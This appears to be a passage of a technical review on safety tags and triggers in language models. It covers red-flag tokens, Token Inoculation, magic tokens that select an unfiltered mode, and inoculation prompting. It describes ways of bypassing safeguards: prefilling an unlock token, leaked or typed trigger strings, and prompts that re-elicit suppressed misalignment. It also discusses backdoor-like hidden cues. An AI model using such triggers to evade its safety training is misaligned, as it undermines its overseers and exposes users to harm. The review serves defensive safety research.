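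These results have the same weakness as the DExperts figures, but it is more serious here because Detoxify both assigned the tags in training and scored the finished model's output. Any kind of toxicity that Detoxify misses would have entered training under the good tag and gone undetected in the evaluation.

Korbak and colleagues also report no results for text generated under the bad tag. In every test, the software supplied the good tag and blocked the bad one. The paper therefore shows that the good tag steers the model, but not how toxic the model becomes under the bad tag. With such a low cut-off, the bad tag alone might produce mostly ordinary text.

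### Web addresses as tags

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) used the address of the website each document came from, such as en.wikipedia.org, as a tag instead of a special token. The method, MeCo, puts the address in front of each document for the first 90% of pretraining and trains on plain documents for the last 10%. Unlike with the good and bad tags in the previous experiment, the model isn't trained to predict the addresses.

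The plain documents at the end are needed because a model trained only on tagged text performs badly without a tag. When Gao and colleagues left out this stage, accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, was 28.8%, compared with 42.7% for an ordinary model. Korbak and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by leaving 1% of sentences untagged. A provider that plans to withhold the bad tag and doesn't want to supply a good one every time needs a measure like one of these.

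Gao and colleagues mainly wanted faster learning, and their model with 1.6 billion parameters matched the average test score of an ordinary model that had used 50% more data. The addresses also steered the model's output. When the prompt began with en.wikipedia.org, the generated text was several times less toxic than an ordinary model's text without an address. The Wikipedia address also reduced toxicity in the ordinary model, presumably because web addresses already occur in normal training text, but the reduction was smaller.

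The address affects accuracy as well as tone. On a test of common-sense questions, the 1.6-billion-parameter model got 54.7% right with no address, 60.9% after the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% after that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Even an invented address, factquizmaster.com, improved performance on common-knowledge questions. The model can apparently use the words in an address it has never seen, so its tags are less restricted than CTRL's, which come from a fixed list, and anyone who can type a plausible address can write a tag.

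*Steerable by Design* keeps the condition out of the text and supplies it through a separate encoder. The model can use the encoder's output when it predicts words, but words in the prompt can't overwrite it. The conditions are much richer than "good" and "bad". They are features found by a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations down into many parts that are easier to interpret. If the operator leaves a feature unset, the model predicts it from the text so far. This brings P(c | prefix) back in for that feature, so the protection depends on which features the operator sets.

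### Output tags

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict a special warning token meaning "potentially unsafe content". They first scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). They then inserted the token into each unsafe passage, at random positions amounting to 5% of its length, but never into safe text.

The random placement turns the model into a classifier. At any given position, the tag comes next 5% of the time if the passage is unsafe and never if it is safe. A model that predicts it perfectly therefore learns:

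P(tag | prefix) = 0.05 × P(unsafe | prefix)

If the model gives the tag a 4% chance, the implied probability that the passage is unsafe is 80%. FUDGE's classifier makes the same kind of forecast, because it also learns from prefixes that carry the label of the whole text. Here, though, the deployed model makes the forecast as part of its ordinary next-token prediction.

An alarm that goes off when the tag's probability reaches a fixed threshold could miss harmful text late in a reply. The text a user sees contains no tags, whereas an unsafe training passage of 100 tokens would have had only a 0.6% chance of containing none. For a perfect predictor, a long stretch without tags is therefore strong evidence of safety, so the tag's probability would tend to fall as the reply gets longer.

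Maini and colleagues avoid most of this problem by comparing candidates of equal length with each other. Their method is a version of beam search, in which the software develops several partial replies (beams) at once and keeps the most probable ones. Safe Beam Search adds a filter:

1. Extend each beam with each of its most likely next tokens.
2. For each extended candidate, run the model one step ahead and record the probability that the tag comes next.
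3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the rest, keep the most probable candidates as the new beams, and repeat.

Suppose the software keeps two beams and the reply so far is "It failed because you are". With invented figures:

| Next word | Probability of the word | Probability that the tag follows | Implied chance of unsafe text | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
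| missing | 40% | 0.1% | 2% | kept |
| stupid | 30% | 4.0% | 80% | dropped |
| a | 20% | 0.8% | 16% | dropped |
| using | 10% | 0.2% | 4% | kept |

Ordinary beam search would have kept "missing" and "stupid". The safe version drops "stupid", but it also drops "a", which would usually have led to a harmless continuation such as "a bracket short". It always keeps the less harmful half of the candidates and discards the rest, even when all of them are fine or all of them are harmful. Like DExperts, it can only choose among options the deployed model supplies, so it helps if the model has also learned to include refusals among them.

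### How much the warning tag adds

Maini and colleagues taught the model to refuse harmful requests and made several other changes to its training data. They had a language model rewrite moderately unsafe text (scores 1 to 3) so that it explained the risks. They turned the worst text (scores 4 and 5) into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. They then turned those dialogues into educational articles about why the requests are wrong.

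The researchers tested these measures on models with 1.7 billion parameters. After pretraining, every model went through the usual instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests and includes some examples of refusals. All the models then looked about equally safe. Next, the researchers fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The problems are harmless, but this kind of fine-tuning often weakens a model's safety training, and a customer who only wants a better maths tutor could weaken it by accident.

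| Training | Attack success rate after fine-tuning on mathematics |
| --- | --- |
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education (all data measures) | 20.0% |
| All data measures, with the tag in pretraining | about 8% |
| Ordinary pretraining, with the tag only in fine-tuning | about 30% |

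Training on only the safest text made the model slightly more compliant than training on everything. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Adding the tag then lowers the compliance rate from 20% to about 8%, even though the tagged passages put harmful text back into the training data. Of the insertion rates they tried (3%, 5% and 10%), 5% worked best.

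Maini and colleagues draw their main conclusion from the last two rows: a tag has to be there from pretraining, because fine-tuning only covers up what the model has already learned. The evidence for this is weaker than the gap between 8% and 30% suggests. The model in the last row started from ordinary pretraining, so it may have lacked the rewritten text, refusals and moral education as well as the early tag. If so, it should be compared with the 38.8% baseline, which means adding the tag late lowered the rate by about 9 percentage points. Adding it early lowered the rate by about 12 points, from 20%. The early tag still did far better in relative terms, removing about 60% of the remaining successful attacks against roughly 23% for the late one. It is also unclear from the paper's description of this comparison whether the 8% model used Safe Beam Search, so some of the improvement may come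 from the search and not from the tag's effect on what the model learned.

Earlier results from Korbak and colleagues, on a much smaller scale, support starting early. In their personal-information experiment, models trained with tags throughout had a leakage score of 0.0013. The score was 0.0018 for models that learned from the detector's scores only in the second half of training, and 0.0023 for those that did so only in the last tenth. The difference was larger under attack. A model trained with tags throughout took ten rounds of adversarial prompts to leak as much as a late starter did after one.

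### When to start

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), who include much of the Safety Pretraining team, returned to this question in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained four 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. For three of them, they introduced the tag and the data measures at the start, after 20% of training, or after 60%, and used only safe text until then. The fourth saw only safe text throughout.

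The best starting point depended on the method used to generate replies. With Safe Beam Search, starting immediately gave the safest models, both before and after fine-tuning on mathematics. With ordinary sampling, which does not use the tag, a later start was often better. Models that started at 20% or 60% were safest after pretraining and instruction tuning, and a start at about 20% was best after the mathematics fine-tuning.

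A plausible reason for the difference is that Safe Beam Search needs accurate tag probabilities, and a model trained with the tag from the start gets more training in predicting it. Sam and colleagues checked this by training simple classifiers to tell safe from harmful text using the models' activations. The classifiers worked best on models trained with the tag from the start. With Safe Beam Search, these models refused slightly more harmless requests, but their answers to the rest were more helpful.

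An early start wasn't best against every attack, even with Safe Beam Search. Sam and colleagues also tested strings of characters that an algorithm had optimised, separately for each model, to make it comply with harmful requests. Against these, the models that started at 20% or 60% held up much better than the one that started immediately. Nobody has a tested explanation for this. A model that starts earlier also sees more refusals and rewritten text, so the difference may not come from timing alone. Sam and colleagues reply that safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of such text, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own.

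### Red flag tokens

Few developers can afford to repeat pretraining to add a tag. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) added a tag by fine-tuning finished chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Phi families. For the tag, they used a reserved token in each model's vocabulary that had no other use.

They took harmful answers and inserted the red flag at a random point in each. The fine-tuning minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

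L = a · L_flag + b · D_after + c · D_harmless

L_flag is low when the model gives the flag a high probability at each position up to the insertion point. For two of the models, training skipped the first few tokens of the answer so that the model wouldn't learn to judge only the request. The other two terms keep everything except the flag as it was, by measuring how far the model's word probabilities have moved from the original model's. D_after covers the rest of the harmful answer after the flag, and D_harmless covers ordinary conversations.

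This is a much smaller change than training a model to refuse, which replaces an entire answer with a different one. But the fine-tuned model still writes the harmful answer if its existing safety training fails, so the provider has to check the flag's probability at each step and withhold the reply if it exceeds a threshold. The threshold was 0.1% for the Llama and Phi models and 1% for Mistral. Lowering it catches more harmful replies but raises more false alarms, so it plays a role similar to α in a guided system. The provider also has to hide the flag from users.

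Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models on 159 harmful requests, and counted a defence as successful if the model refused or the flag passed its threshold. The defence was nearly perfect against prefilling and against attackers who asked the same question up to 16 times. The flag can still appear after a prefilled "Sure, here is how", and the software can also check the words that the attacker wrote. The flag kept working in conversations of up to about 2,000 tokens, although each training example contained only one question and one answer. Scores on general knowledge tests barely changed.

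If Maini and colleagues are right, adding the flag late should make it fragile. Xhonneux and colleagues looked at a harsher case, in which a customer uses the provider's fine-tuning service to train the model on about 100 harmful examples. They stored the flag training as a separate set of weight changes, called a LoRA module, and added it to the model again after the customer had finished. This restored much of the model's ability to flag harmful answers. A version that had learned to put the flag only at the beginning of an answer did almost as well against prefilling, but much worse after the harmful fine-tuning. A flag added late may therefore be good enough for a provider that can reapply it after every change to the model.

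*A2D* (2025) applies a related idea to diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and can fill them in any order. A2D blanks out random parts of harmful answers and trains the model to fill the gaps with the token that normally marks the end of a text. This token then both flags the harm and stops the model from writing the harmful passage. Because the blanks in training can fall anywhere in the answer, the model can stop at any stage, whatever order it writes in.

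### What the tag gains over a guide

With a control tag, the provider doesn't have to run a second model, so it doesn't need to fit a guide into memory or make sure two models share a vocabulary. An input tag adds only a few tokens to the prompt. A red flag adds almost no computation, because the model already computes the flag's probability when it predicts the next token.

Safe Beam Search takes more computation than ordinary beam search. With ten beams, ordinary beam search runs the model on ten partial replies per step. If each beam has five possible continuations, the safe version has to run the model on all 50 before it can discard any. FUDGE also has to run its classifier on every candidate continuation, but Safe Beam Search has to run the full-sized deployed model. A small external guide could well need less computation.

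A model with an internal tag may also detect harm more accurately than a small external guide. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that as models improve, attackers get more ways to disguise a request, for example by writing it in a language with little training data. A small guide may not understand such a request, whereas a model that understands it well enough to answer should also be able to recognise that the answer is harmful. This would be an advantage over a guide like TinyLlama, which has trouble with arithmetic. So far this is mostly an argument, because the experiments here used models of modest size and none compared an internal tag with a small guide as the deployed model grew.

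The judgement also depends on the labeller of the training data, which is usually another model. Detoxify has about as many parameters as the models that Korbak and colleagues trained. Maini and colleagues labelled text for a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the help of a 7-billion-parameter one. They had rejected a Llama model because it overestimated harm so often. It rated an article about robotic sunglasses 4 out of 5 for harm, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. For the largest models, the labeller would probably have to be smaller than the model in training, to limit the cost. The deployed model might then learn a better concept of harm than its labeller has, or it might reproduce the labeller's mistakes.

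An external guide has the advantage of being separate from the deployed model. An attack that distorts how the deployed model processes a request can affect both its refusal and its warning flag. Xhonneux and colleagues saw something like this when they disabled the part of each model's activations that produces refusals. The Llama model still produced the flag, but the attack succeeded against the Mistral and Phi models. They recommend combining the flag with other defences, including external classifiers, because the flag and the other defences are less likely to fail on the same request.

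A guide is also easier to replace, since a small one like those in DExperts can take only minutes to train. To add a new kind of misbehaviour to a tag from pretraining, a provider has to relabel the data and retrain the deployed model. Fine-tuning alone may not be enough if Maini and colleagues are right that a tag added late in training is fragile.

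## Can users or attackers set off the behaviour behind a tag?

Token Inoculation, by Lee and colleagues, marks hazardous biology with a special token that is designed so only the provider can use it. The model learns to answer dangerous questions after the token and to refuse the same questions without it. The provider's serving stack never adds the token for public users. The hazardous knowledge stays in the model, so safety depends on preventing users from accessing that knowledge.

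### How the token gets its meaning

Lee and colleagues start from a finished chat model and train it further on 5,000 documents about hazardous biology, mixed with 10,000 general ones. To decide which sentences to mark, they collected sentences with laboratory terms and sentences with clinical terms, converted each into a vector with a small language model, and averaged each group. The direction from the clinical average to the laboratory average serves as a hazard axis:

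hazard(s) = cos(v(s), m_lab − m_clinic)

Here v(s) is the vector for sentence s, and the cosine is close to 1 if the vector points in nearly the same direction as the axis. A sentence that scores above 0.15 gets the token in front of it. About 40% of the sentences in the hazardous documents scored above this threshold.

This score is crude because it is based on wording. In the paper's example passage, the one marked sentence lists the immune cells that control the Epstein-Barr virus, which is ordinary immunology. A cut-off that marked 86% of the sentences made the model worse at harmless virology, while one that marked only 25% left it answering more of the hazardous questions.

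The model is then fine-tuned on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, each with the token followed by an answer. For 500 of these questions, the training data also includes a copy without the token, followed by a refusal. About 7,000 ordinary examples are included to maintain the model's general ability. The model is never trained to predict the token, so, unlike Korbak and colleagues' models, it doesn't learn to write it.

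Fine-tuning seems to make the token suppress refusals, and marking seems to link the token to a subject. Lee and colleagues examined word scores near the last layer of Qwen2.5-14B, a chat model with 14 billion parameters. Adding the token lowered the score of "Sorry" by 5.5, which divides its odds by about 245, and raised the score of "virus" by 2.5. When they skipped the marking and only fine-tuned, the token still lowered the scores of refusal words but no longer raised the score of "virus".

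### Typing the token

The serving tests used four-option questions on hazardous biology, with harmless virology questions as a comparison. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B:

| Condition | Hazardous questions: correct | Hazardous questions: refused | Virology: correct | Virology: refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 79.2% | 0.0% | 53.6% | 0.0% |
| Provider supplies the token | 80.4% | 0.0% | 53.6% | 0.0% |
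| No token | 10.1% | 86.3% | 45.2% | 25.3% |
| User types the token | 8.2% | 88.8% | 37.3% | 38.0% |
| User types it, but the tokenizer doesn't include it | 2.3% | 97.3% | 15.7% | 77.7% |

When the provider supplies the token, the model does as well on the hazardous questions as it did before training. A user who types the same token into a question gets slightly more refusals than one who doesn't.

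The difference is the token's position. The serving stack adds markers to a chat model's input to show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. In fine-tuning, the token that unlocked an answer always came at the start of the reply, directly before the answer. A token that a user types ends up inside the question, and the model never learned to give the answer in response to a token there.

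It is less clear why typing the token increases refusals. In the first stage the token stood in front of hazardous sentences, so it may make a question look more hazardous. But refusals rise even further when the tokenizer doesn't include the token and splits the typed string into five ordinary pieces, which weren't used that way in training. Typing the token made Llama 3.1 refuse almost everything, including 99% of general-knowledge questions. Perhaps the models had partly learned to refuse when a question contains something odd.

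A programmer who can write the opening words of the reply can put the token where the provider would, so the token's position doesn't stop them. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend that providers keep the token out of anything a customer can send. One way is to process customers' text with a tokenizer that lacks the token, so that nothing they type can turn into it.

The protection also sometimes fails without any attack. With no token, the model answered 13.7% of the hazardous questions and got 10.1% of all the hazardous questions right. About 74% of its answers were therefore correct, which is nearly the original model's accuracy. In a free-form version of the test, at least one of three AI judges found potentially usable hazardous detail in 6.9% of the replies, compared with 45.0% for the original model and 3.5% for a model that had learned only to refuse.

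A provider can add another round of refusal training, using jailbreak prompts. After Lee and colleagues did this with the free-form version, its accuracy on hazardous questions was 1.3% without the token and 43.6% with it, close to the original model's 42.7%. The model that had learned only to refuse scored 0.5% with the token after the same extra training. Further safety training can therefore leave the token able to restore the knowledge. This is useful to a provider that wants to use the knowledge internally, but such training won't help much if someone else gains control of the token.

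Lee and colleagues limit the method to models with closed weights. They think an open-weight release would need additional defences that act on the weights. Even for a hosted model, the serving tests score only the text the model writes, although the threat model also lets the adversary see the logits.

### Why teach the model the dangerous answers?

A provider could avoid creating a tag that can set off the behaviour by training the model only to refuse. When Lee and colleagues tried this, the model refused 97 of 166 harmless virology questions in a multiple-choice test, while the Token Inoculation model refused 33.

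To test whether knowing the answers makes refusals more precise, they varied the share of correct answers behind the token from 30% to 100%, in five steps. They kept the refusal data and the training settings fixed and trained five models at each step. They then measured selectivity:

selectivity = 1 − (share of harmless questions refused) / (share of hazardous questions refused)

A model that refuses only hazardous questions scores 1, and one that refuses both kinds equally often scores 0. The "no token" row in the table scores 1 − 25.3/86.3 = 0.71. Models that answered more hazardous questions correctly with the token also tended to be more selective without it, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across 24 models after the researchers excluded one.

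That is moderate evidence. The researchers controlled the share of correct training answers, but the 0.54 relates selectivity to how much each model ended up knowing, which partly depends on chance. In a version with longer written answers, selectivity had a correlation of 0.68 with the knowledge a model ended up with and 0.52 with the share of correct training answers. The 0.52 is the cleaner test, and with 15 models it is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Wrong answers may also do harm in ways other than reducing knowledge, such as making the training data less consistent.

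### Secret strings

Si, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, went further and built a harmful mode on purpose. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 11,000 sensitive prompts, each paired with a safe and constructive answer, an unfiltered answer and a refusal. A random eight-character string in the system prompt, which they call a magic token, selects the mode. The unfiltered mode is meant for a company's own testers, who use harmful output to look for weaknesses. The refusing mode lets a moderation system shut down a conversation that looks risky.

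The table shows what each mode produced, averaged over five English test sets.

| Selected mode | Safe and constructive | Harmful | Refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 95.8% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| Unfiltered | 31.8% | 67.8% | 0.4% |
| Refusing | 11.4% | 0.0% | 88.6% |

The unfiltered mode looks less reliable than it is, because one of the test sets includes many harmless prompts. On the unsafe prompts in that set, 71% of the replies were harmful. (The company's own classifier judged the replies. It agreed with human reviewers on 97.5% of a sample.)

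The token in Token Inoculation can be public, as long as outsiders can't put it at the start of a reply. But a magic token is ordinary text that anyone can type. The server places it in the system prompt, and Si and colleagues rely on users never seeing it. Guessing it is impractical, since there are about 2.8 trillion eight-character strings of lower-case letters and digits. A leak is more likely, whether through an employee, a log file or a model that repeats its system prompt.

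Si and colleagues tested a version of the model trained on both English and Chinese safety rules, using a random string or no system prompt. Their score gives full marks for a safe and constructive reply, half marks for a refusal and nothing for a harmful reply. In English, the model scored 97.5 out of 100 with the correct safe string, 94.0 with no system prompt and 90.8 with a random string. The original Qwen3-8B scored 78.3. The model therefore still behaves fairly safely with a wrong string, which the researchers attribute to Qwen3's earlier training.

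Still, a random string did worse than no string, and the same was true in Chinese (88.3 against 91.5). The average score doesn't show whether the lost points came from extra refusals or extra harmful replies. More importantly, these tests only simulate a user who guesses wrong, not one who has learned the right string and types it into a message, as Lee and colleagues did with their token. After a leak, a provider could filter the string out of users' messages, but changing the string would take new training.

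The design resembles "sleeper agents", models that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024 to behave harmfully when given a hidden cue, and that still did so after further safety training. Si and colleagues reply that their strings are explicit controls for secure, auditable settings, not covert triggers. The purpose does differ, but someone who had obtained the string and could place it in the system prompt could still use it to set off the behaviour.

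### Prompts as tags

An attacker may not need the tag to set off the behaviour. Most of the evidence comes from inoculation prompting, the technique that Token Inoculation builds on, which uses a plain-language sentence as the tag.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. During training, a system prompt said that the model always speaks Spanish. When they removed the prompt after training, the model answered in English but often still in capitals.

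They then applied the technique to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Training with a system prompt that described the assistant as malicious, then removing the prompt, almost eliminated these answers. The models still wrote insecure code or showed whatever other narrow behaviour they had been trained on.

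Two possible explanations for why this works have different implications for safety. Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the bad examples less surprising, so training is less likely to change the model's general character. If so, there may be little hidden misbehaviour left to trigger. Alternatively, the model may learn the misbehaviour in full but express it only in contexts that resemble training, in which case the prompt can turn it on.

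The evidence is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that a meaningless string didn't protect the model trained on insecure code, which fits their explanation. But Lee and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Riché and Warncke, who found that irrelevant patterns can reproduce a substantial part of the published effect. *Conditional misalignment* cites a small experiment by Bejjani in which the prompts that best suppressed misalignment also triggered it most strongly when he put them back. Both mechanisms probably contribute, in proportions that depend on the model and the prompt.

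### A token without a history

Some other prompts can trigger the same behaviour as a plain-language prompt, perhaps because they share words and ideas with it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* tests whether a newly invented token avoids this. Such a token has no meaning at first, and the developer can prevent the model from writing it.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a base model with 120 billion parameters on 300 million tokens of invented documents about AI systems. In these documents, the systems misbehave only in a special mode named by the token, and a commentary explains that this is for research. The researchers then taught the model to chat and fine-tuned it on about 18,000 examples of dangerous financial, medical and sporting advice. During fine-tuning, a system prompt placed the model in the special mode, and the researchers then tested it without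 the token.

On questions like those in the fine-tuning data, 49% of answers were misaligned without the method and 21% with it. On other misalignment tests, the rate fell from 41% to 17%. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better than the method on questions like the fine-tuning data and about equally well on the other tests.

The researchers then replaced the token in the system prompt with ordinary words for an isolated or artificial setting.

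| System prompt | Misaligned answers, similar questions | Misaligned answers, other tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No cue | 21% | 17% |
| Weakest of three related cues | 38% | 27% |
| Strongest of three related cues | 51% | 37% |

The strongest cue raised the rate of misbehaviour on similar questions to about the level of a model without the protection. The same cues had no effect before the fine-tuning on bad advice, so they don't cause misbehaviour by themselves. The token had no meaning at first, but the model had to learn one from documents in ordinary English. It seems to have linked bad behaviour to the general idea of a special test setting, which other words can also evoke.

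The method's results were also hard to reproduce at other model sizes. It wasn't consistently effective on a 30-billion-parameter model. On a 550-billion-parameter model, it reduced misalignment on the other tests but not noticeably on questions like the training data. The researchers had tuned the settings for the 120-billion-parameter model, so these results may be due more to tuning than to size. More documents didn't reliably help either. Misalignment was lowest with 300 million tokens and higher again with 1.8 billion, perhaps because the model had then read so many descriptions of misbehaving AI systems that restricting the misbehaviour to a special mode had less effect.

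Part of the benefit may depend little on what the documents say. When the documents said only that the special mode made the AI talk about baking or a famous bridge, or that the mode changed nothing, misalignment still fell by 9 to 13 percentage points on average. This seems closer to the second explanation of inoculation prompting, in which the model associates bad behaviour with whatever was present during training.

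### Harmless and opposite prompts

The cues in that experiment were at least related to the token, but *Conditional misalignment* found triggers that would be much harder to predict. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an inoculation prompt that described the assistant as malicious. The model later gave misaligned answers under system prompts that asked only for honesty or truthfulness. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code did so under the same prompts.

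They also used a dataset that teaches a model to adopt Hitler's persona when a question has an unusual format. Without inoculation, the models identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of replies to questions in that format. With inoculation and no system prompt, the rate was at most 1% in seven of the ten trained models. When the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, the rate was close to 100%, so inoculation had made the problem worse for this trigger.

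The persona also returned under some prompts that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt, and under some that shared only a few words with it. Results varied a lot between training runs. Under one harmless prompt, some models never showed the persona and others showed it 90% of the time. With a different inoculation prompt, only very similarly worded prompts brought the persona back. A provider could therefore learn little about one trained model from thorough tests of another.

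Opposite instructions may work as triggers because they can still put the model into an internal state close to the one it had in training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* measures this closeness in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers recorded the activations h(q, t) just before the model began its reply to question q under system prompt t. They compared these with μ, the average over the inoculated training examples:

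similarity(t) = average over q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

After training on harmful advice with inoculation, the smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt. Across many other prompts, the rate of misaligned answers tended to rise with the prompt's internal similarity to the inoculation prompt, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. Similarity of wording and meaning, measured by a separate text model, predicted the rate less well, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51.

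The gap was wider in a second test, where inoculation had suppressed a habit of writing in capitals. The correlations were about 0.9 for internal similarity and slightly negative for text similarity. This may be because a prompt that forbids capitals looks a lot like one that demands them.

These are correlations in two models from one family. Some of the prompts asked directly for bad advice as well as resembling the training context, so instruction-following could explain part of the result. The measure could still help a provider choose which prompts to test first, but it can't list every trigger, and it requires access to the model's activations, which an ordinary customer doesn't have.

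Most of these triggers were system prompts, which gives an ordinary chat service some protection. But the educational framing that GPT-4.1 responded to, described earlier, was in the user's message. A user could write something similar without intending an attack.

None of this shows that Token Inoculation has the same weakness. Its training includes refusals to the same questions without the token, whereas inoculation prompting gives the model no examples of how to behave without the prompt. Those refusals might make the behaviour harder to set off without the token, but this is a guess, because the serving tests included the token itself but not prompts that merely resemble the training context.

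### Can better training weaken the triggers?

The experiments with GPT-4.1 may exaggerate the problem for large developers. In most of these experiments, the model learned from text written by another model or a person. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model learns from its own attempts (on-policy training) and often writes out its reasoning first. According to *Conditional misalignment*, Anthropic has reported that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in a production setting of this kind, and has begun using it to train its Claude models. However, those evaluations left out the training prompt, so they don't show how strong a trigger the prompt had become.

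Dubiński and colleagues looked at both differences with a dataset of deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. After GPT-4.1 trained on its own wrong answers, restoring the inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after it trained on another model's wrong answers. Harmless and opposite prompts no longer had any visible effect. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 a lot, but the same approach didn't help Qwen3-32B.

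Training on answers with full reasoning also lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate with the inoculation prompt restored, to 3.1% compared with 18.4% after training on ordinary answers. Most of that drop may not come from the reasoning itself, because the rate was already down to 6.3% when the researchers generated answers with reasoning and then deleted the reasoning before training. They suggest the empty reasoning tags left in the data may have had an effect of their own.

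On-policy training alone doesn't seem to be enough to stop other prompts from setting off the behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* includes reinforcement learning experiments in which the model learned from its own answers, without written reasoning. Replacing the token with English synonyms, or stating that the model was not in the special mode, often still brought out misaligned answers. One experiment rewarded the model both for giving dangerous advice and for following formatting instructions. Afterwards, formatting instructions alone made misaligned answers more likely. This hardly happened with ordinary inoculation prompting, possibly because the prompt was such an obvious cue that the model relied less on the format.

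Another approach is to train directly against the trigger. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a method that takes an inoculated model, restores the inoculation prompt, and trains the model to answer as it would without the prompt. This suits a developer who only wanted the prompt as a temporary aid, but it would disable the mode that a company using magic tokens wants to keep. The method also needs a known trigger, and Dubiński and colleagues found many triggers that nobody would think to list.

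*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with a LoRA module, like the one Xhonneux and colleagues used for their red flag. The researchers first put the unwanted trait into the module. They then attach it and keep it fixed while the model learns its task, and remove it before deployment. Unexpected triggers were much weaker than with inoculation prompting. The method also works for traits that no prompt can bring out, such as abilities the model doesn't have yet. The confidence intervals in the overall comparison with other methods were wide, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

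Prompts may still trigger misalignment after a finished model's weights have been edited to suppress it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a model edited this way became misaligned again under an inoculation-style prompt, though this result comes from a single test point.

### Bad data without a tag

Even if a provider never uses a tag, the model can still learn a trigger from whatever else the bad examples in its training data have in common.

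*Conditional misalignment* shows that a subject can work as a tag even when nobody has labelled the bad training examples. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained something poisonous. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions. When they changed the same questions to mention fishing or the sea, it gave misaligned answers up to 8.7% of the time on the questions they highlight.

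The effect was larger with insecure code. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. But when instructed in the system prompt to answer in a code-like format, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the standard questions revealed almost no misalignment.

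Further training on good examples helped much more than dilution. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the code-like format, still about ten times as often as without it. That rate is low for a single user but not for a service that handles millions of conversations.

Untagged triggers are in one way harder to manage than a control tag, because a provider that hasn't noticed its bad data doesn't know which inputs to block and test. A provider that uses a tag knows at least one. Attackers can also plant a trigger by slipping examples into the training data. Tan and colleagues simulated this with 6,000 examples of insecure code that contained a secret string and 6,000 examples of secure code that didn't. An inoculation prompt that mentioned only "an unusual token" greatly weakened the string's effect,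 even though the prompt didn't name the string and the researchers didn't mark the bad examples. Since this defence is an inoculation prompt, it could leave new triggers behind.

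## Does an external guide remove the switch or move it?

Most weaknesses of control tags arise because tags sit in the model's input, where users also write. The steering strength of an external guide is a number in the provider's software, so no message can contain or imitate it. But a deployed model trained on ordinary web text has itself learned the misbehaviour, so there is still something to elicit even when a separate guide holds that knowledge too.

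### Forgetting by subtraction

The clearest example comes from unlearning, a field that tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain documents, such as private records or a copyrighted novel. Most unlearning methods retrain the deployed model to do badly on those documents. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, instead train a guide, which they call an assistant, to memorise them. Their method, ULD, then subtracts the assistant's logits from the deployed model's:

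z_new = z − α · z_assistant

The assistant is in effect an anti-expert for facts. It is trained to predict the unwanted documents, including paraphrases of them, and to give every word the same probability on all other text. These uniform predictions protect the deployed model's other knowledge, because subtracting the same number from every logit leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged.

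One of the paper's illustrations uses the prefix "Isaac Newton was a famous". With invented figures and α = 1:

| Next word | Deployed model | Assistant | Guided | Guided, sign reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| physicist | 80% | 90% | 18.2% | 98.6% |
| painter | 10% | 5% | 40.9% | 0.7% |
| actor | 10% | 5% | 40.9% | 0.7% |

For "Aristotle was a famous", an ideal assistant would give each word a third, and the deployed model's probabilities would stay as they were.

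The assistant takes little compute to train. Ji and colleagues copy the first 8 of the deployed model's 32 layers and train a LoRA module of fewer than 20 million weights on top, leaving the deployed model's own weights unchanged.

ULD was tested on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented writers. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had learned about all of them, and the guide had to make it forget 20. The scores below measure how much the wording of the model's answers overlaps with that of the correct answers.

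| System | Writers to forget | Other writers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on all writers, no guide | 98.6 | 98.2 |
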